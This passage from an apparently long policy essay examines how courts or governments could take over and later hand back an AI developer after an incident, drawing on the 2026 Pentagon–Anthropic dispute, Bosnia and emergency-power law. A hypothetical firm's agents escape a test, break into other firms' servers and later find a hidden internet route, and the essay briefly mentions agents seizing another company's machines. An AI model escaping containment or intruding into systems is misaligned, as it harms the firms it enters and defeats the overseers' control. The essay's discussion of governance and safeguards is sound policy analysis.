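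Compensation can start before any trial. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP promised $20 billion, and an independent administrator paid about $6.2 billion to some 220,000 people and businesses in a year and a half. Claimants who accepted a final payment usually gave up the right to sue. This suited those who needed money quickly but may have been a bad deal for others. An AI developer's victims might be harder to find, because a firm may not know that an agent entered its servers.

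The last part of rebuilding is permission to resume operations, given in stages. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, the undamaged one beside it was already shut for refuelling. The regulator kept it shut for six years while it examined the repairs and the managers' competence. During that time, it emerged that some operators had cheated in their licensing exams. A six-year shutdown would put most AI companies out of business, so an AI regulator would have to take smaller steps, decide faster and accept more risk of error.

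| Step | What AI companies have tried | What the rest is inferred from |
|---|---|---|
| New charter and board | OpenAI in 2023 and 2025, though not after losing control of its systems | State-building research |
| Divided authority | In part: a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a release | The failures of companies that let one person decide |
| Outside evaluators | Short visits; Anthropic and OpenAI promised permanent access in September 2026 | Court-appointed monitors |
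| Independent investigation | One, on OpenAI's terms, in August 2026 | Air-crash investigation |
| Compensation | Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books | Deepwater Horizon |
| Staged resumption | In part: the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos before lifting all controls | Three Mile Island |
| Vetting after a forced removal | No known case | Iraq, Germany and Japan |

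No AI company has combined all of these. The companies that tried parts of them kept or soon reinstated their leaders, so none of these trials shows how staff behave under a new controller they did not choose.

### An invented company's first year

Tarn is a hypothetical AI developer with 1,500 employees and sales of $200 million a month. Its agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of 40 other firms. The chief executive hid this for two months and then ignored an injunction, so a judge has dismissed him and appointed a receiver.

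In the first month, the receiver takes the suspect model offline and serves customers with an older one. Sales fall to $140 million a month against costs of $170 million, so the receiver borrows $360 million, with the court's approval, to cover the year's shortfall. The sixty employees who could start training runs, move weights or change the monitoring lose that access at once but keep their jobs and pay. Twelve get it back within a week, under supervision, because somebody has to keep the systems running.

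During the second and third months, a retired judge and two outside engineers examine all sixty. Their published criteria are whether a person ordered or hid the break-ins, falsified logs, or ignored an alarm they were responsible for acting on. They clear 45, move nine to other work and dismiss six, including two junior engineers who edited logs. Dismissing the top three layers of management instead would have removed 80 people from Tarn, including a manager who had reported the agents twice, and kept both junior engineers.

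The judge has meanwhile appointed five temporary directors. They spend months three to five working on the charter with a group of engineers. The engineers point out that the first draft would require the safety director's signature about 300 times a day. The final version requires it only for runs above a certain size and for any agent with internet access. Shareholders will elect a permanent board after the new rules have operated for six months.

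The incident report comes out in month four. The investigators find that the alarm had gone to a manager whose bonus depended on the model's launch date, so the directors arrange for future alarms to go to the safety director as well. Tarn sets aside $100 million for the 40 firms. By month nine, 34 have accepted an average of $1.5 million each, and the other six are suing.

Small training runs without internet access start in month five, after the evaluators have watched a shutdown rehearsal. In month seven, Tarn gets permission to let agents work on its internal code. In month eight, one agent finds a forgotten route to the internet. The monitors catch it within the hour, but the evaluators still send Tarn back a stage for six weeks, and a dozen researchers resign in frustration.

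After a year Tarn can do medium-sized training runs and offer a new model to 50 customers. It has lost 120 employees, or 8 per cent, and two rivals have released better models. The largest training run is still forbidden. The lenders want it to begin, because they doubt that Tarn can repay them without it, and the receiver has started to agree.

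## How is the intervener kept from becoming the next illegitimate controller?

Whoever takes over a strategic system gains the power that made its old controller dangerous. A receiver who starts to agree with the lenders, as at Tarn, is a mild case. A government could do far more harm, because it already has police, soldiers and spies. It could also exaggerate an emergency to take the system. Honest and dishonest officials would describe an emergency in much the same words, so the limits on an intervener have to work even when nobody knows its motives.

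### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The closest real case is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. The government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its model on new terms and penalised the company when it refused, but never took it over.

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under looser terms than the public ones. These terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the defence department used the model. The department did not treat the limits as a danger at the time.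 It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. Agencies may buy people's location and browsing records without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. According to Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore less about what the department should do than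 about whether a supplier could hold it to those limits.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei (2026) refused, though he stressed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first leading developer to put models on the government's classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the department's last offer had made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

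*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic's technology as a danger to national defence and the other as essential to it. Rozenshtein thought the government had an arguable case for making Anthropic sell the existing model without the contractual limits, but a weaker one for making it retrain Claude, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the order might compel Anthropic to express values it rejects. But Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the department's terms for unclassified work.

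Shortly before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic noted in court that the department also wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

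### Two courts disagree

Anthropic challenged one designation in San Francisco and the other in Washington. In San Francisco, Lin issued a temporary order against the government in March (reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*), and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government had also backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude once the department had installed it. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic and had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

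On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that officials could now label any contractor a supply chain risk if they disliked its lawful restrictions. According to the National Law Review article, the majority's reasoning could even cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

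The rulings on the label can both stand, because the two laws use different words. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found retaliation, while the appeals court found that the department had failed to agree a contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls these findings inconsistent. The judges had both sides' emails and public statements, and several months to consider them. If they could not agree on the government's motive, a safeguard that depends on proof of bad faith will often fail.

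Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Meanwhile the department can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic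 from the rest of the government.

Emil Michael, the department's head of research, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of another outlet's article. The restrictions he described are considerably broader than the two limits in the court record.

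### Who had the right to decide?

The department could claim democratic authority because it answers to an elected president who commands the armed forces, whereas Amodei was not elected. If officers had to check a supplier's terms before carrying out a lawful order, the supplier would in effect share command with them. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department.

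Anthropic could claim ownership of Claude, a contract the department had accepted, and better knowledge of where the model fails. Companies may normally refuse to sell a product for a use they think unsafe. But owning Claude gave Anthropic no mandate to set national policy on surveillance. An "all lawful uses" term protects the public only as well as the law does. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the rules for military AI, which would suit both claims better than a contract negotiation.

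With Congress yet to act, the least troubling outcome would have been for the department to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The department clearly had authority over its own purchases, but it was unclear whether that authority extended to Anthropic's unrelated business with other companies. Anyone who intervenes in an AI developer should likewise use only the powers needed to remove the danger, and not add unrelated penalties to make the company give in.

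### Export controls and government shares

Michael also sits on the president's task force on superintelligence. In October he vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The export control order against Fable 5 in June had already taken that model off the market quickly.

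A company cannot easily tell what it must do to count as cooperative. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objects that officials need not meet any threshold or publish their reasons, and that companies may sign "voluntary" agreements only because they fear unstated penalties. A company could still bring constitutional claims, contrary to Cato's claim that it could not turn to the courts, but these are much harder to prove when the reasons are secret.

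The government can also gain influence over companies by buying shares. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that it has bought into 40 companies in a little over a year. The government began in August 2025 with 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, becoming its largest shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants already due to Intel. Klaassen calls these purchases bids for control without an exit strategy. The government's control of Intel is limited because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But nothing obliges it to sell, and it could use its shares as leverage for as long as it keeps them.

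Officials have reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or a cut of the profits, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which opposes any such deal. Ownership would give the government a reason to avoid shutting a company down. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November, so a tenth of it would be worth almost $200 billion, and an emergency order could wipe out much of that. An intervener that takes shares during a rescue should therefore have a date by which it must sell them. The rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set no such date, and both were still under government control 17 years later.

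### Testing the safeguards against bad faith

The Cato Institute also proposes limits on the emergency powers of US state governors. A governor could declare an AI emergency only on objective findings, for instance from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse after about 14 days unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Lawmakers would also rule out the most sweeping powers, such as commandeering property.

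A dishonest government could get round the requirement for objective findings by filling the technical body with loyalists. America's testing centre would be a poor choice for this role because of its ties to the White House. The body's members should have fixed terms, and the official seeking the power should not be able to dismiss them. The wording of the trigger also matters, because "an AI system disabled part of the power grid" is much harder to stretch than "manipulate" or "fail to cooperate".

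Time limits work best when the power ends unless another body votes to renew it. US presidents must renew a national emergency every year, but Congress can end one early only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Successive presidents have kept the emergency over Iran going since 1979. If emergencies lapsed unless Congress voted to renew them, either chamber could end one by refusing.

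Several states, including Pennsylvania, Kentucky and Ohio, adopted rules of this kind after Covid-19. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. That August, lawmakers let a separate emergency over opioid deaths end, which the governor had been renewing every 90 days since 2018. Supporters of the declaration thought it was still useful, so a legislature can also end a power too early. Cato observes that the states passed these reforms after governors had already used the powers, which made the debate more partisan.

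Officials who lose an emergency power can sometimes pursue the same aim under another law. In October 2020 Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Within days the state health department reissued many of the same restrictions under a different law. The Pentagon similarly kept one designation of Anthropic after losing the other. A statute on AI emergencies should therefore bar the government from doing this once a court or the legislature has ended its emergency power. Officials could still respond to a new incident, but they would need new evidence.

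Prompt court review is useful only if judges will question the government. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. The United States was at war with Iran, and the court weighed that against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Its final ruling came more than five months later. A government could cite a war or secret evidence in almost any AI emergency. The law could require a hearing within three days, put the burden of proof on the government, and give the judge a technical adviser with a security clearance. Judges might still defer to the government, but officials would have to defend their evidence early enough for the company to recover.

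Officials acting in bad faith can classify their reasons or write plausible ones, but this is harder when they must record those reasons before acting. The memorandum in Anthropic's case was weak evidence partly because it came so late. An intervener should file its full reasons with the court when it acts, publish everything that would not help an attacker, and have no right to add new justifications later.

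Split custody of the key protects a sealed copy of the weights but not a model in use, because the chips need the complete weights to run it. An intervener who controls the data centre could copy them. If three of five keyholders can unlock the sealed copy, no single authority should appoint or be able to dismiss more than two. A government could still threaten the others with prosecution. A keyholder abroad would be harder to threaten, but few governments would accept a foreigner's veto over a strategic system.

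The most important limit is a ban on using the seized system for the intervener's own ends. Otherwise, a government that took over a developer for safety reasons could give itself the surveillance tools the developer had refused to sell it. The law should list the permitted uses, such as keeping essential services running and finding out what went wrong, and forbid the rest. It should also cover what the model produces, because an intelligence agency might return the weights but keep a list of software flaws the model had found.

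Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it could not have enforced a ban on particular uses. To enforce one, an outside certifier would need a live copy of the usage logs, and employees would need the right to refuse a forbidden task and report it directly to the court. If a judge found a forbidden use, the intervener's authority should end at once and control should pass to a different court-appointed administrator.

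### Bosnia's High Representative

Even an honest intervener may stay too long. The Dayton agreement ended Bosnia's war in December 1995 and created the post of High Representative, a foreign official who oversees the civilian side of the peace. In 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, the group of countries and organisations that supervises the post, let the High Representative impose laws and dismiss elected officials. Paddy Ashdown, then High Representative, dismissed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials in one day in 2004. When Bosnia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that people dismissed in this way had no effective means of appeal, Ashdown's successor issued an order forbidding any domestic review of his decisions.

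The council first tried to close the office by setting a date. In June 2006 its steering board planned for closure on 30 June 2007. But a constitutional reform had just failed, and that autumn's election campaign deepened the country's divisions. The board postponed the closure by a year because it thought Bosnia wasn't ready. President Clinton had likewise said in 1995 that American troops would stay for about a year, but they stayed until 2004.

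In February 2008 the board that supervises the High Representative replaced the date for closing the office with five objectives and two conditions. One objective is an agreement on how the central government and Bosnia's regions should divide state property. Bosnian leaders have never agreed on this, and each side can block a settlement. Another objective is to entrench the rule of law, which nobody can measure precisely. The board also decides whether Bosnia has met the conditions. The office was still open at the end of 2025, 30 years after the Dayton agreement.

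Bosnia has not returned to war, and defenders of the office can reasonably argue that closing it in 2007 might have been worse. But foreign troops deserve some of the credit for the peace. Bosnian politicians have also had less reason to compromise while a foreigner could make unpopular decisions for them. The staff and shareholders of an AI developer could likewise come to rely on a receiver to make unpopular decisions.

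### When to hand an AI developer back

Handback is the return of control from an intervener to a lasting, legitimate controller. The terms should combine a date with conditions that the company can meet without the agreement of anyone who benefits from delay. These would suit a developer that had lost control of its agents:

| Condition | Possible measure | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The company can stop its systems | It passes 30 unannounced shutdown tests in a row, each within an hour | Outside evaluators |
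| It knows where its models are | Its list of copies matches the cloud providers' records for 90 days | Outside evaluators |
| The people with the most dangerous access are trustworthy | A panel has examined everyone who can move weights or switch off monitors | The vetting panel |
| Its controller is legitimate | The owners have elected a board under the new charter | The court |
| The intervener has kept nothing | An audit finds no unauthorised use or missing copies, and all its keys have stopped working | Auditors whom the intervener did not choose |

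These measures are less certain than they look. A company that would fail one shutdown test in ten still has about a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 in a row. To be equally confident that it fails no more than one test in a hundred, evaluators would need to see roughly 300 passes in a row. An audit also can't prove that the intervener has no hidden copy of the weights. Still, each measure gives a clear result, unlike a goal such as "entrench the rule of law".

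The intervener should not certify any of the conditions, since it could prolong its own power by finding fault. The company should not either. The certifiers should have a fixed deadline and publish their findings, and a judge should then order the handback. If the owners caused the original problem, the judge may first have to approve a new board or require them to sell.

Suppose the law sets a period of six months, with at most two extensions of three months each. If the company meets the conditions in month four, it gets control back then. If it still fails the shutdown tests in month six, the legislature can vote for an extension based on the published results. After a year, the intervener must leave even if the company still fails. A court could still bar the company from its largest training runs until it passes the tests. The dangerous activity would then remain prohibited after the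 intervener left, and managers would gain little by waiting for the deadline.

A year may be too short if the systems are still escaping. The legislature could then pass a new law, but it would have to do so openly and explain why a shutdown or a monitor was not enough.

### Would the limits make intervention too slow?

The most serious objection is that safeguards against a dishonest government could also keep an honest one from stopping an escaped system in time to prevent a disaster. OpenAI's agents took wide control of Hugging Face's machines in less than a day, so an independent finding that took two days would have come too late. A pause also becomes harder to justify if waiting makes it less likely to work.

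Cato replies that its reforms would not prevent a governor from acting in the first hours. That is true of the time limits and the legislature's vote, which apply after the governor has acted. But the objective trigger might delay the governor, because somebody has to gather and check the evidence first.

| Limit | Delay before a pause | Delay before a removal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent technical finding | Hours or days, unless it can follow the pause | Days |
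| Written reasons deposited with a court | Minutes | Hours |
| Court hearing | None if it follows the pause | Days |
| Expiry without a legislative vote | None | None |
| Split custody of stored weights | None | None |
| Ban on the intervener's own use | None | None |

The law could let an official order a pause of up to 72 hours with only written reasons, but require the independent finding and a hearing for a longer one. Removing the controller would also require both, unless the controller openly defied the pause. A dishonest official could impose a baseless 72-hour pause, which would be expensive for a company. The law should therefore forbid a second pause without new evidence and require compensation for the company if a court finds the first unjustified.

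A dishonest intervener can also do some harm quickly. Officials could copy a model's weights within hours, long before a hearing on the third day. The ban on the intervener's own use of the system and the rules on custody therefore have to apply from the first minute. Cutting the data centre off from outside networks makes it harder both for the system to escape and for officials to send themselves a copy. An independent technician should watch anyone who enters with a portable drive.

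None of these limits can force a government to give up control of the system if it ignores its courts and legislature. Its orders would then work only if keyholders, engineers and cloud companies carried them out, and many of these people and companies would probably hesitate to refuse while the law was unclear. A statute could make refusal easier by stating in advance that the intervener's authority ends on a particular date, that nobody has to obey it afterwards, and that anyone who helps it keep using the system is breaking the law.
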